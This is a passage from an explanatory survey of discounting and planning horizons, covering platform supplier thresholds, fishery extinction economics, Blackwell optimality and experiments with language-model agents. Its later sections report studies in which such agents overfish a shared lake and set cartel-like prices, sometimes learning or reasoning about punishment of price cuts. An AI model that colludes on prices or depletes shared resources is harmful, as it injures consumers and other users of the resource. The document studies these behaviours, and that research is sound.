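A platform does not know its suppliers' thresholds, and a supplier's departure may be the first clear sign that it has misjudged one. Sending a supplier too few users can do much more harm than sending too many. If B needs four users and the platform sends five, users lose 1 per period. If B needs five and the platform sends four, B leaves and users lose 22 per period. In the long run, the platform should send the fifth user if there is more than about a 1 in 23 chance that B needs it. Mladenov and colleagues likewise suggest raising the estimated thresholds to leave a margin of safety. Experimenting with lower exposure is risky when departures are permanent because a mistake cannot be undone, just as the tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues could not recover a forest that did not grow back.

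If the platform asks suppliers how many users they need, they have reason to exaggerate. Suppose B needs four users and claims to need six. The platform will send it three of A's users instead of one, since a total of 97 is far better than 76. If B claims to need seven, the platform can no longer satisfy both suppliers, because A needs four and there are only ten users. It has to choose one, and it chooses B, because B alone provides 93 while A alone provides 76. B therefore gets the whole market by exaggerating, even though the objective was meant to keep both suppliers.

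Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules under which people with private information have no reason to misreport it. Boutilier and colleagues recommend it as a framework for recommenders but consider it impractical to ask everyone on a platform to state their full preferences. The platform would have to infer much of this information from behaviour, which suppliers can also manipulate, for example by posting less to appear close to leaving.

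Guaranteed exposure can also change what suppliers make. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) finds that newcomers have little reason to invest in quality if early exposure is scarce, or if the standard for further promotion is too lenient or too strict. Support works better when newcomers get a fair trial and further promotion depends on the result. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) presents a model in which spreading exposure more randomly leads creators to make content with broader appeal, so a platform could keep many suppliers and still lose variety.

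### Poor suppliers and dependent suppliers

The simplest way to keep competing suppliers is to guarantee each one a minimum share of recommendations, but this also protects suppliers that nobody wants. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with three creators, two groups of 100 users and one group of ten. Creator 1 is worth 0.9 to each user in the large groups. Creator 2 is worth 0.9 to each user in the small group, 0.4 to each user in one large group and 0.1 to each user in the other. Creator 3 is worth 0.1 to each user in the small group and nothing to anyone else. Creators are likely to leave if they reach fewer than 21 users, or 10% of the total. Matching each user with the creator they value most gives Creator 2 only the ten users in the small group, and if it leaves, the benefit to each of them falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

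A guarantee of 10% for every creator keeps Creator 2, but the platform must also show Creator 3 to 21 people. If 10% is a strict threshold, the total benefit per period is then about 165, less than the 182 that Creator 1 would provide alone. De Pasquale and colleagues also consider a guarantee proportional to how much users value each creator. If it is just large enough to give Creator 2 its 21 users, Creator 3 gets less than one user, and the total is about 183. They add that an equal guarantee may still be justified if an unpopular creator is the only one to represent some viewpoint or would improve with an audience.

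Supporting a supplier also gives the platform power over it. In the ten-user example, the platform can withdraw B's fourth user at any time. Suppose B needs an income of 40 per period and earns 10 from each user. If the platform starts to take a fifth of these earnings, B needs five users, and the platform can keep it in business by sending it another user who prefers A. The platform gets its fee, and that user gets a slightly worse match. Users still have two suppliers, but the platform decides which suppliers survive. If neither users nor suppliers can go elsewhere, the platform itself has a monopoly. Boutilier and colleagues list the absence of rival platforms among the unrealistic assumptions of their own example.

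A platform's revenue can also diverge from its users' welfare. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) analyses a monopoly platform funded by advertising. The platform sometimes recommends content that is worth less to viewers than the attention it takes, because a larger audience encourages the creator to make better content. If the platform knew how much each viewer valued quality, it could maximise viewers' benefit and recover all of it through advertising. Without that knowledge it can recover only part of the benefit, so it has less reason than viewers do to support creators. Creators' private knowledge of their own ability makes supporting them harder still, and whole niche categories may disappear. The case for long-run matching therefore depends on an objective that counts users' welfare, which a profit-maximising platform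 may not choose.

### When a single supplier is best

Even an objective that counts users' welfare in every future period sometimes leaves only one supplier. Huttenlocher and colleagues compare the platform's choice to packing a knapsack. If the number of users is fixed, each supplier takes up space equal to its threshold, and the knapsack's capacity is the total number of recommendations. Suppose A and B each need six of the ten users, so the platform can't keep both. Best matching keeps A, the favourite of seven users, and gives a total welfare of 76 per period. The long-run optimum keeps B, which everyone likes fairly well, and raises the total to 93, but B is still a monopolist.

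A single supplier can also be best when there are enough users to sustain two. In the example with 210 users, the small group gains 7 per period from keeping Creator 2, and the users whom the platform redirects lose 5.5. If Creator 2 needed 25 users instead of 21, the redirected users' loss would rise to 7.5 and total welfare would be higher without Creator 2. In the first example, if all ten users got 10 from A and 9 from B, keeping B would reduce the total from 100 to 96.

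This last result assumes that A behaves the same after B has left. In the model of Mladenov and colleagues, there are no prices and each supplier's quality is fixed, so a second supplier is valuable only to the users who prefer it, not as a fallback if A fails or as a check on what A charges. If A reduced each user's benefit by more than 0.4 once it was alone, for instance by raising its price, the total would fall below 96 and users would have been better off with both suppliers. A platform can account for this without changing its objective, but it must predict how A will behave without a competitor.

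## Discounting and the exhaustion of renewable resources

In the ten-user example, losing a supplier caused damage within one period, so even an impatient platform had reason to prevent it. When damage builds up slowly, the discount factor alone can determine whether an optimiser preserves a resource or uses it up. Economists have worked this out in most detail for fisheries. Like a platform's suppliers, a fish stock can sustain itself only while enough of it remains, and its loss is permanent.

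### A sole owner

Suppose one owner holds a stock worth 100 that grows by 5% a year. The habitat cannot support more than this, so any growth that the owner does not harvest is lost. The owner can sell the whole stock now for 100, or sell only the growth and receive 5 a year forever, starting in a year. Economists usually express impatience as a discount rate δ (delta), where γ = 1/(1 + δ). The yearly income is worth

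5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + … = 5γ/(1 − γ) = 5/δ

At a discount rate of 10%, a stock that yields 5 a year forever is worth 50, so an owner who can sell it for 100 sells everything. At 2% it is worth 250, and the owner keeps it. The switch comes at 5%, a discount factor of 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Selling at 10% makes sense if other investments pay 10%, because the 100 from the sale then earns 10 a year, twice as much as the stock.

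Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, applied this kind of reasoning to wildlife. According to *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, a 1962 study of Pacific halibut had concluded that a private owner would never reduce a fish stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate. Clark showed that under certain conditions the owner would make the most money by wiping out the species.

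One condition concerns growth. A common model is F(x) = rx(1 − x/G), where x is the size of the stock, r is its growth rate when it is very small, and G is the size at which it stops growing. One more animal adds F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/G) to the yearly growth. If the cost of harvesting does not depend on the size of the stock, the owner keeps an extra animal only if it yields at least as much as the money from selling it would earn. The most profitable stock x* therefore satisfies

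r(1 − 2x*/G) = δ, or x* = (G/2)(1 − δ/r)

With r at 5% and G at 1,000 animals, a stock of 500 gives the largest sustainable catch. An owner with a discount rate of 1% keeps 400 animals, one with 2% keeps 300, and one with 4% keeps 100. At 5% or more, the owner keeps none. In this model, a longer horizon therefore raises the stock gradually, rather than switching the owner from exhausting it to fully protecting it.

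*The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) explains that Clark's result holds only if the price exceeds the cost of catching an animal even when almost none are left. Fish scattered across the ocean become harder to find as their numbers fall. Suppose a fish sells for 10 and costs 1,000/x to catch, where x is the number of fish left. Once the stock falls to 100, another catch brings no profit, and even an owner who values only the present stops. Sinn shows that with costs of this kind, extinction is never the best plan, even for a species that grows very slowly. But species that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may be cheap to catch down to the last fish.

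Economists disagree about how often Clark's conditions hold. In 2007, Grafton and colleagues claimed in *Science* that real fisheries face no threat of extinction from a profit-maximising owner, even at high discount rates, and Clark disputed this. The dispute concerns a formula for the catch, h = qEᵅxᵝ, where E is fishing effort, x is the fish stock and q is a constant. Extinction is never profitable for the owner if α + β is greater than 1, but some combination of price, cost and discount rate makes it profitable if the sum is 1 or less. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* points out that Grafton and colleagues' own estimates of α and β for one fishery add up to exactly 1.

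### Stocks that are already small

Rising costs protect a species only if harvesting stops in time. In the example above, harvesting stops at 100 fish, but if the species needs 150 to reproduce successfully, it dies out anyway. *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979) shows that when anyone may harvest, extinction depends entirely on whether the minimum viable population is larger than the smallest population worth exploiting. The minimum viable population plays the same role as a supplier's viability threshold.

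A patient sole owner can also choose extinction if the stock is already close to this minimum. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves that if some animals are still profitable to catch once the stock is below the minimum, extinction is always the owner's best plan for a small enough stock, even at a low discount rate. Just above the minimum, the stock grows so slowly that the owner would have to wait too long for a worthwhile harvest.

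For example, suppose a stock needs 100 animals to survive, can reach 200, and has 101 now. Only the surplus above 100 grows, at 5% a year, so the surplus takes about 94 years to grow from 1 to 100. After that, the owner can harvest 5 animals a year forever. If each animal is worth 1, this plan is worth about 39 today at a discount rate of 2%, while catching all 101 animals now is worth 101. At 1%, waiting is worth about 195, so a more patient owner would preserve the stock. But if the surplus were only a hundredth of an animal (for fish measured by weight, say), the wait would double, and catching everything now would be worth more even at 1%.

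Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that an owner whose discount rate exceeds the growth rate of the species may still spare a large stock when profit does not rise in proportion to the harvest. Fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful, so the owner has a reason to keep them besides the new fish they produce. Whether a species survives therefore does not depend on the discount rate alone. A designer who lengthens an optimiser's horizon should do so before the optimiser has run down the stock, because the same horizon may not be enough afterwards.

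### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Any fixed discount factor below 1 makes the distant future negligible. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss 200 years from now counts about one seventeen-thousandth as much as the same loss today. One alternative is to score a policy by its average reward per period over an unlimited run:

average = limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t as t grows without bound

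If rewards are uncertain, r₀, r₁ and so on stand for their expected values. In the stock example, harvesting the growth gives an average of 5 a year. Selling everything gives an average of 0, because the single payment of 100 is spread over an endless future. Maximizing average reward therefore protects the stock without requiring the designer to choose a discount factor.

The main defect of the long-run average is that it doesn't change with any finite loss. An owner who harvests nothing for the first thousand years and then takes 5 a year has the same average as one who takes 5 a year from the start. In some cases the average doesn't exist. If income is 1 for one year, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four and so on, with each period twice as long as the last, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3.

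Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, avoids the problem of the wasted thousand years. It requires a policy that is best at every discount factor close enough to 1. If Vᵧ(π) is the discounted value of policy π, a policy π* is Blackwell optimal when there is some γ* below 1 such that

Vᵧ(π*) ≥ Vᵧ(π) for every policy π and every γ between γ* and 1

The inequality must hold from every starting state. An owner who begins harvesting now does better at every discount factor than one who wastes a thousand years first, so the second policy is not Blackwell optimal. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average, but the converse does not always hold.

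*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. The reason is a 1966 result, described in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), that the best policy changes only a finite number of times as the discount factor rises from 0 to 1, so it stays the same after the last change.

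The designer still needs to know how high γ must be, and this depends on the resource. For a choice between selling everything and harvesting the growth, the threshold is 0.952 if the stock grows by 5% a year and about 0.990 if it grows by 1%. A more serious defect is that under Blackwell optimality, any finite loss is worth taking for a permanent gain, however small. A policy that gives up a million now to earn one more per year forever is preferred, because its discounted total is higher at every discount factor above about 0.999999. Average reward has the same defect, so an optimiser with either objective would readily take heavy losses for a lasting advantage.

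### Chichilnisky's criterion

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, looked for an objective in which neither the present nor the future alone determines how plans are ranked. The present alone determines the ranking if, whenever one plan ranks above another, there is a date after which nothing that happens could reverse their order. Every discounted sum has this property when yearly rewards are bounded, because the rewards after a late enough date add up to too little to close the gap between the two plans. The future alone determines the ranking if changing the rewards in any finite number of years never affects it, as with the long-run average.

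Chichilnisky's solution is to add a term for the long run to a discounted sum. If u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the utilities of successive generations, the criterion is

W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + … + φ(u)

The weights λ are positive and have a finite sum. When utility settles towards some level, φ(u) is a positive multiple of that level. For utilities that never settle, *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) relies on a theorem showing that φ can be extended to cover them. Chichilnisky also proves that, under standard regularity conditions, every criterion that satisfies both requirements has this form.

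The table compares four plans for the stock worth 100. The discount rate is 10%, and the last column adds 20 times the long-run yearly income to the discounted sum.

| Plan | Discounted sum | Average per year | Chichilnisky's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest the growth every year | 50 | 5 | 150 |
| Wait 100 years, then harvest the growth | less than 0.01 | 5 | just over 100 |
| Sell everything now | 100 | 0 | 100 |
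| Sell 99 now, let the rest regrow, then harvest the growth | 99.01 | 5 | 199.01 |

The three plans that end with a full stock have the same average reward. Of the four plans, harvesting the growth every year is the best at every discount factor above 0.952, so it is the Blackwell-optimal one. Chichilnisky's criterion gives the highest score to the plan that sells 99 units and waits about 94 years for the stock to regrow from the last one.

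That plan can still be improved. If the owner keeps half a unit instead of one, the immediate sale brings in more and the long-run income is still 5, so the score rises to about 199.50. Keeping a tenth of a unit raises it to about 199.90. The score approaches 200 but never reaches it, and it drops to 100 if the owner keeps nothing, so there is no best policy. A real population needs at least a few breeding animals, so a best policy would exist, but it would leave the stock on the edge of extinction for the sake of a quick sale.

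Chichilnisky reports that, for renewable resources in general, a best path exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. The economy then approaches the highest level of utility that it can sustain forever. A weight of 1/t² on a reward in year t meets this condition, with a discount rate of roughly 20% after ten years and 2% after a hundred. Chichilnisky cites experiments in which people's discount rates also fell, from about 15% for periods of up to five years to about 2% for a century. However, if the owner makes a new plan each year and counts t from that year, the high early rate applies every year, and the owner keeps postponing the conservation that the original plan called for.

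*Avoiding extinction* (Chichilnisky, 2009) shows that the criterion is equivalent to maximising discounted utility subject to a constraint on long-run survival. A designer might therefore set such a constraint directly, with a safety margin, for instance by forbidding the owner to let the stock fall below 50. This would rule out the plan that sells 99 units, but the designer would need to know enough about the stock to choose the limit.

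### Why sharing defeats patience

The calculations so far assume that whoever spares a fish can catch it or its offspring later. When several parties harvest the same stock, someone else may catch that fish first. Sinn notes that under free access, an unharvested fish has no value to the individual harvester.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for testing language models. Its rules are simple enough to show the difference. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see one another's catches and can talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. The agents can sustain a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 each.

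A sole owner of this lake could take 100 tons at once or 50 tons every month. Over an unlimited number of months, the steady catch is worth 50/(1 − γ) tons, so a discount factor γ above 0.5 is enough to save the fish. Suppose instead that five agents share the lake, and one expects the others to catch everything they can next month. If it leaves a ton in the lake, that ton becomes two, but an equal share of these is only 0.4 tons. The agent gets more by taking the ton now, even if its discount factor is 1.

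Restraint can be the better choice if each agent expects the others to hold back too. An agent that keeps to 10 tons a month gets a total worth 10/(1 − γ). If it takes the 60 tons that the other four leave, it gets 60 once and destroys the stock. Keeping to 10 is better when γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. But if every agent expects the rest to empty the lake, no single agent can save it, whatever its discount factor. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it, much as it lets rival sellers sustain a high price. If the lake will close after a known number of months, restraint also becomes the worse choice near the end, since 60 tons now is worth more than 10 tons in each of five remaining months.

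Giving the lake to one owner would remove the conflict, but that owner would have a monopoly over the fish and might still exhaust them if impatient enough.

### Language models in a shared fishery

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen language models, the best of which were the leading models of early 2024. Each simulation used five copies of one model and ran for at most twelve months. Besides the lake, they simulated a pasture that shepherds shared and a river that factories polluted, using the same arithmetic for all three. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most models never sustained it that long, and several usually exhausted it in the first month.

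Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a large catch. The agents had no discount factor, so the results are only weak evidence of how patient they were. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. The agents also did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. That prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), includes the exact catch above which the resource would shrink, so the improvement may come partly from having the calculation done for them. A test with a single harvester, such as BioBlue, can separate poor planning from the effects of sharing.

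Piatti and colleagues also had four copies of GPT-4o manage the resource for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 to 34.8. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. A group's restraint can depend on the objective of its least cooperative member, even when the rest have learned to conserve.

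Later studies separate these causes more carefully. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites Willis and colleagues (2025), who found that agents made to consider future consequences explicitly sustained a shared resource better than myopic agents did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares language models with selfish users who give different weights to the future, and with a calculated social planner to check that sustainable use was possible.

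In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each of the five agents now needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent can draw on savings after a poor catch, but leaves permanently if they run out. Rehm varied how many fish the lake could support. In the abundant version, the lake yields 50 units a round and the agents need 35. In the second, the lake's capacity declines, and its total yield is just enough if the agents save in the early rounds. In the third, capacity declines so far that the yield falls to 28 units a round, too little for five agents.

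In half of the simulations the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or expel a member. Each row of the table covers 40 runs of up to twelve rounds.

| Fish supply | Laws | Reached the end with at least one agent | Reached the end without starvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No | 72.5% | 52.5% |
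| Abundant | Yes | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Just enough | No | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Just enough | Yes | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Too little | No | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Too little | Yes | 25.0% | 2.5% |

The third column is closest to GovSim's survival rate. In the abundant lake, the eight models averaged 72.5% without laws, well above the best model of 2024. This suggests real progress, although Rehm used only the fishery, the easiest of the original settings, and gave agents savings and a minimum need. The benefit of laws is less certain. The increase from 52.5% to 75% has a p-value of 0.035 on its own, but 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons.

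The version with just enough fish is the harder test of foresight, because everyone can be fed, but only if the agents save while fish are plentiful. The agents avoided starvation in only 5% of runs, with or without laws.

When there was too little fish for everyone, the agents often proposed to expel a member but seldom approved it. Across all three versions, they passed only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose preview named the member to be expelled. When Rehm let the models reason longer in the version with too little fish, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful runs involved removing members. Rehm's measure counts these as successes because the expelled agents did not starve. An objective that scored only the fishery's survival would likewise favour leaving it to fewer users, and could be met with a single user.

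Letting one agent pass laws without a vote helped less, with 15% of runs free of starvation. Rehm also gave the group a common reserve of 100 units, which it could distribute by law. Again 27.5% of runs ended without starvation, but in ten of these eleven runs all five agents remained. At the lowest yield of 28 units, the group falls 7 units short each round, so the reserve could have covered the gap for fourteen rounds.

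## Patience and price-fixing

Patient agents can save a shared fishery because each one holds back now so it can catch more later. Rival sellers that keep their prices high also hold back, since each could win the others' customers by charging a little less. A longer planning horizon can therefore raise prices for the same reason that it can preserve fish.

### The collusion threshold

Suppose that several sellers charge a high price for as long as all of them do, but after any price cut they all charge the competitive price forever. Game theorists call this threat of permanent price war a grim trigger. Let C be a seller's profit per period while the high price lasts, and N its profit under competition. Let D be its profit in the one period when it undercuts rivals that still charge the high price. A seller that never cuts its price gets

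C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ)

A seller that cuts its price now gets D once and N in every later period:

D + γN + γ²N + … = D + γN/(1 − γ)

The seller keeps to the high price if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives the condition

γ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

In a market for identical goods where a single seller would make a profit of 1,600, two colluding sellers make 800 each. If one undercuts the other by a cent, it gets almost all of the 1,600 for one period, and then competition reduces its profit to zero. For collusion to last, the sellers' discount factor must be at least (1,600 − 800)/1,600, or 1/2. Five sellers make only 320 each, so each has more to gain by cheating, and the threshold rises to 4/5. With n sellers it is 1 − 1/n.

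As with the shared lake, patience makes collusion possible but doesn't ensure it. The condition also assumes that no seller knows when the market will end. In a known last period, nobody can punish a price cut, so everyone cuts. Sellers in the period before then have no future cooperation to protect, so they cut too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Language models in the vending machine test still formed cartels, even though the simulated year had a known end.

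The threshold applies to each pricing period, so sellers who change prices more often are in effect more patient. If sellers value profits a year away at 0.9 times today's profits and change prices once a year, at most ten sellers of identical goods can sustain the monopoly price. If they change prices monthly, the discount factor per period is about 0.991, and more than a hundred sellers could in theory sustain it.

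*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same condition for two sellers with different products, assuming that a cheating seller drops straight to the competitive price. It also shows that a higher collusive price requires more patience. For example, suppose each unit costs 10 and a seller's sales are 40 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. The competitive price is 20 and the monopoly price is 25. Each seller earns 225 if both charge 25 and 200 if both charge 20. A seller that drops to 20 while its rival stays at 25 earns 250. The threshold discount factor is therefore 25/50, or 0.5. For a collusive price of 22, it is only 0.2. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.3 could sustain a price of up to 23, so a designer who shortens the horizon may lower the collusive price without ending collusion.

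The condition has to hold for both sellers, so one impatient seller is enough to break it. Punishment also requires that somebody notices the price cut. If a rival detects a cut with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the example, a seller whose rival would notice a price cut only half the time needs a discount factor of about 0.67 to keep the price at 25.

### Learning to collude by trial and error

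The formula doesn't show whether software would find such a strategy without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value, Q, for every action in every situation. In a pricing market, the situation can be the prices both sellers charged last time, and the action is the next price. After each period the program updates one entry:

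new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The program usually picks the price with the highest Q, but sometimes tries one at random. The term with γ lets the program learn about retaliation. If a price cut tends to lead to low prices in the next period, the value of cutting falls. A program with γ = 0 would ignore this effect.

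Calvano and colleagues let two of these programs compete in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. They consistently learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below the monopoly price. When one cut its price, the other responded with cuts, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This strategy was more forgiving than a grim trigger. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but was still substantial with three or four.

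Later studies often use their profit index, which is

(average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. But Calvano and colleagues emphasise that high prices alone do not prove collusion. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs that were myopic and had no memory restricted output even more than patient ones. Punishment could not have deterred those programs, so they had probably failed to learn the most profitable choice.

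Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, so it was doubtful that firms would use it. Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them in the same kind of market, and prices rose quickly. Garra later repeated this experiment.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another run that advised against price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. A statistical analysis also found that sellers responded to a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, which is consistent with punishment. The main results held when Fish and colleagues told the models to discount the future, and when they used the newer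 GPT-5.2. However, discounting the future still gives it some weight, and a moderate discount factor can be above the threshold.

### A horizon set in the prompt

Keppo and colleagues tested the effect of the time horizon directly. They gave copies of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters a prompt with a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient agent or 0 for a myopic one. Each agent received its own prices, sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds and, in most conditions, its rivals' prices, but not the demand formula. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each condition ten times.

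As in Garra's market, each unit cost 1 and two sellers would charge about 1.47 under competition, while the monopoly price was about 1.92. By the threshold formula, two sellers could sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor was at least about 0.39, assuming a cheating seller chose its most profitable price cut. The two settings are therefore well below and well above the threshold.

| Sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
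|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient, one of which cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | +7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program with fixed values | 1.51 | +2% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | +8% |
| Two patient, one of them a smaller model | 1.78 | +21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | +36% |
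| Four patient | 1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | +3% |

Pairs of patient agents raised their prices and pairs of myopic agents did not, as the theory predicts. Unequal access to data also lowered prices. In one typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, while the other tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55. Pairing a smaller model with a larger one made little difference to the final price. The smaller model experimented for longer, then followed the larger one.

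The Q-learning programs had learned by playing against each other, and they kept changing their prices in ways that the language model could not steer. Prices never settled in these pairs or in the five-seller markets. For both, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the last round, which understates the average price that sellers charged.

The last three rows also understate the effect of collusion because they use the competitive price for two sellers as the baseline. In the same market, the competitive price is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The increases over these prices are about 46%, 23% and 15%, so prices still fall as a fourth and fifth seller are added.

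Three agents charged more than two agents did. Their price, 2.00, is what a single owner of all three firms would charge, so they reached the monopoly price for their market. But they may have settled on it only because it is a round number and twice the cost. Impatience can't explain why five agents failed to settle, because their discount factor of 0.95 is well above the 4/5 that identical goods would require. They probably had trouble agreeing on a price.

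### Whether prompted patience is real

A model prompted with "discount factor: 0" does not necessarily maximise its current profit. In a typical run with one patient and one myopic agent, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. The myopic agent would have earned the most in that round by charging about 1.55. Its higher price reduced its profit by less than 1%, so it may not have found the best price.

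The gap is much larger for GPT-5-mini, a closed OpenAI model that Keppo and colleagues used to check their results, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents raised their average price to 2.31, or 57% above the competitive level. One patient and one myopic agent averaged 2.00, and two patient agents with unequal data averaged 2.09. All three prices are above the monopoly price, beyond which raising prices reduces total profit. At 2.31, the sellers got only about a seventh of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. Two myopic agents charged 1.05, just above cost, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. A seller that cared only about the current round would have charged far more.

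Patient pairs still charged the most, mixed pairs less and myopic pairs the least, as the theory predicts. GPT-5-mini may have treated the discount factor as a hint about how aggressively to compete, rather than as a weight on future profits. A designer who sets patience through a prompt therefore can't rely on the exact threshold. Keppo and colleagues say they test only the direction of the effect, and they did not try discount factors between 0 and 0.95.

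They also told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how. Patient pairs then charged 1.04. This instruction worked far better than the written ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested in a market where firms chose quantities. But the sellers earned almost nothing, so few firms would want such a prompt. When the agents had unequal data, the same instruction left prices close to the competitive level.

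A discount factor has an exact meaning when a designer applies it to rewards during training. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models with a discount factor of either 0.9 (patient) or 0 (myopic). Patience raised prices only when the rival in training made it profitable not to undercut. When both sellers were copies of the model being trained, both settings led to roughly competitive prices, because the agents learned to add a fixed amount to their cost and ignore each other. When the rival was a program that copied the agent's last price, patient agents learned to keep the monopoly price, while myopic agents undercut it until prices fell to the competitive level.

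### High prices without punishment

To test whether sellers would punish a price cut, Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any difference in the rival's later prices came from the cut. As a control, they calculated how much a rival would lower its price if it were only maximising its current profit. This reduction was between 29% and 44% of the original cut.

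Q-learning programs passed this test. When one seller made the most profitable one-period price cut, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money. The result supports Calvano and colleagues' claim that punishment kept their programs' prices high. The trained language models were less consistent. Those that had faced the price-copying rival charged twice their cost when paired with their own copies and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But while they had learned to avoid being punished, they hadn't learned to punish price cuts themselves. Neither copy reacted when the other cut its price, so undercutting would have been profitable.

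Tran and Yu also trained agents against a rival that often undercut the monopoly price, and these agents learned to match its cuts. When paired with each other, they charged the same prices and earned the same profits as the pairs that never reacted, but in four of nine training runs they made a 10% cut unprofitable. None learned to start the costly price war that would have stopped the rival from cheating, because they rarely tried it. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn differently.

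Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched the cut in full, while a version told to consider only the current period did not. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, all shorter than those of Fish and colleagues. Most models that wrote about price wars never started one. Another model, told to consider only the current period, produced the same statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of punishment. Fish and colleagues' experiment with replaced reasoning still shows that models set higher prices when their reasoning expresses concern about price wars, but that concern may be unfounded.

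Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, also found high prices with little retaliation. Lee put inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers, told them all to maximise long-run profit, and ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit index was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for a DeepSeek model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. The GPT sellers' index was low because they lost customers by charging an average price of 2.62, which was above the monopoly price, and not because they competed hard.

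Claude and Gemini changed their prices often in the first 30 periods and then almost stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own price in the next period only about a fifth of the time. Much of the difference came from the prices at which they started and stopped. For example, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there. A shorter horizon might not lower a price that sellers keep out of habit, because the threshold is based on the assumption that they would cut it if they didn't fear retaliation.

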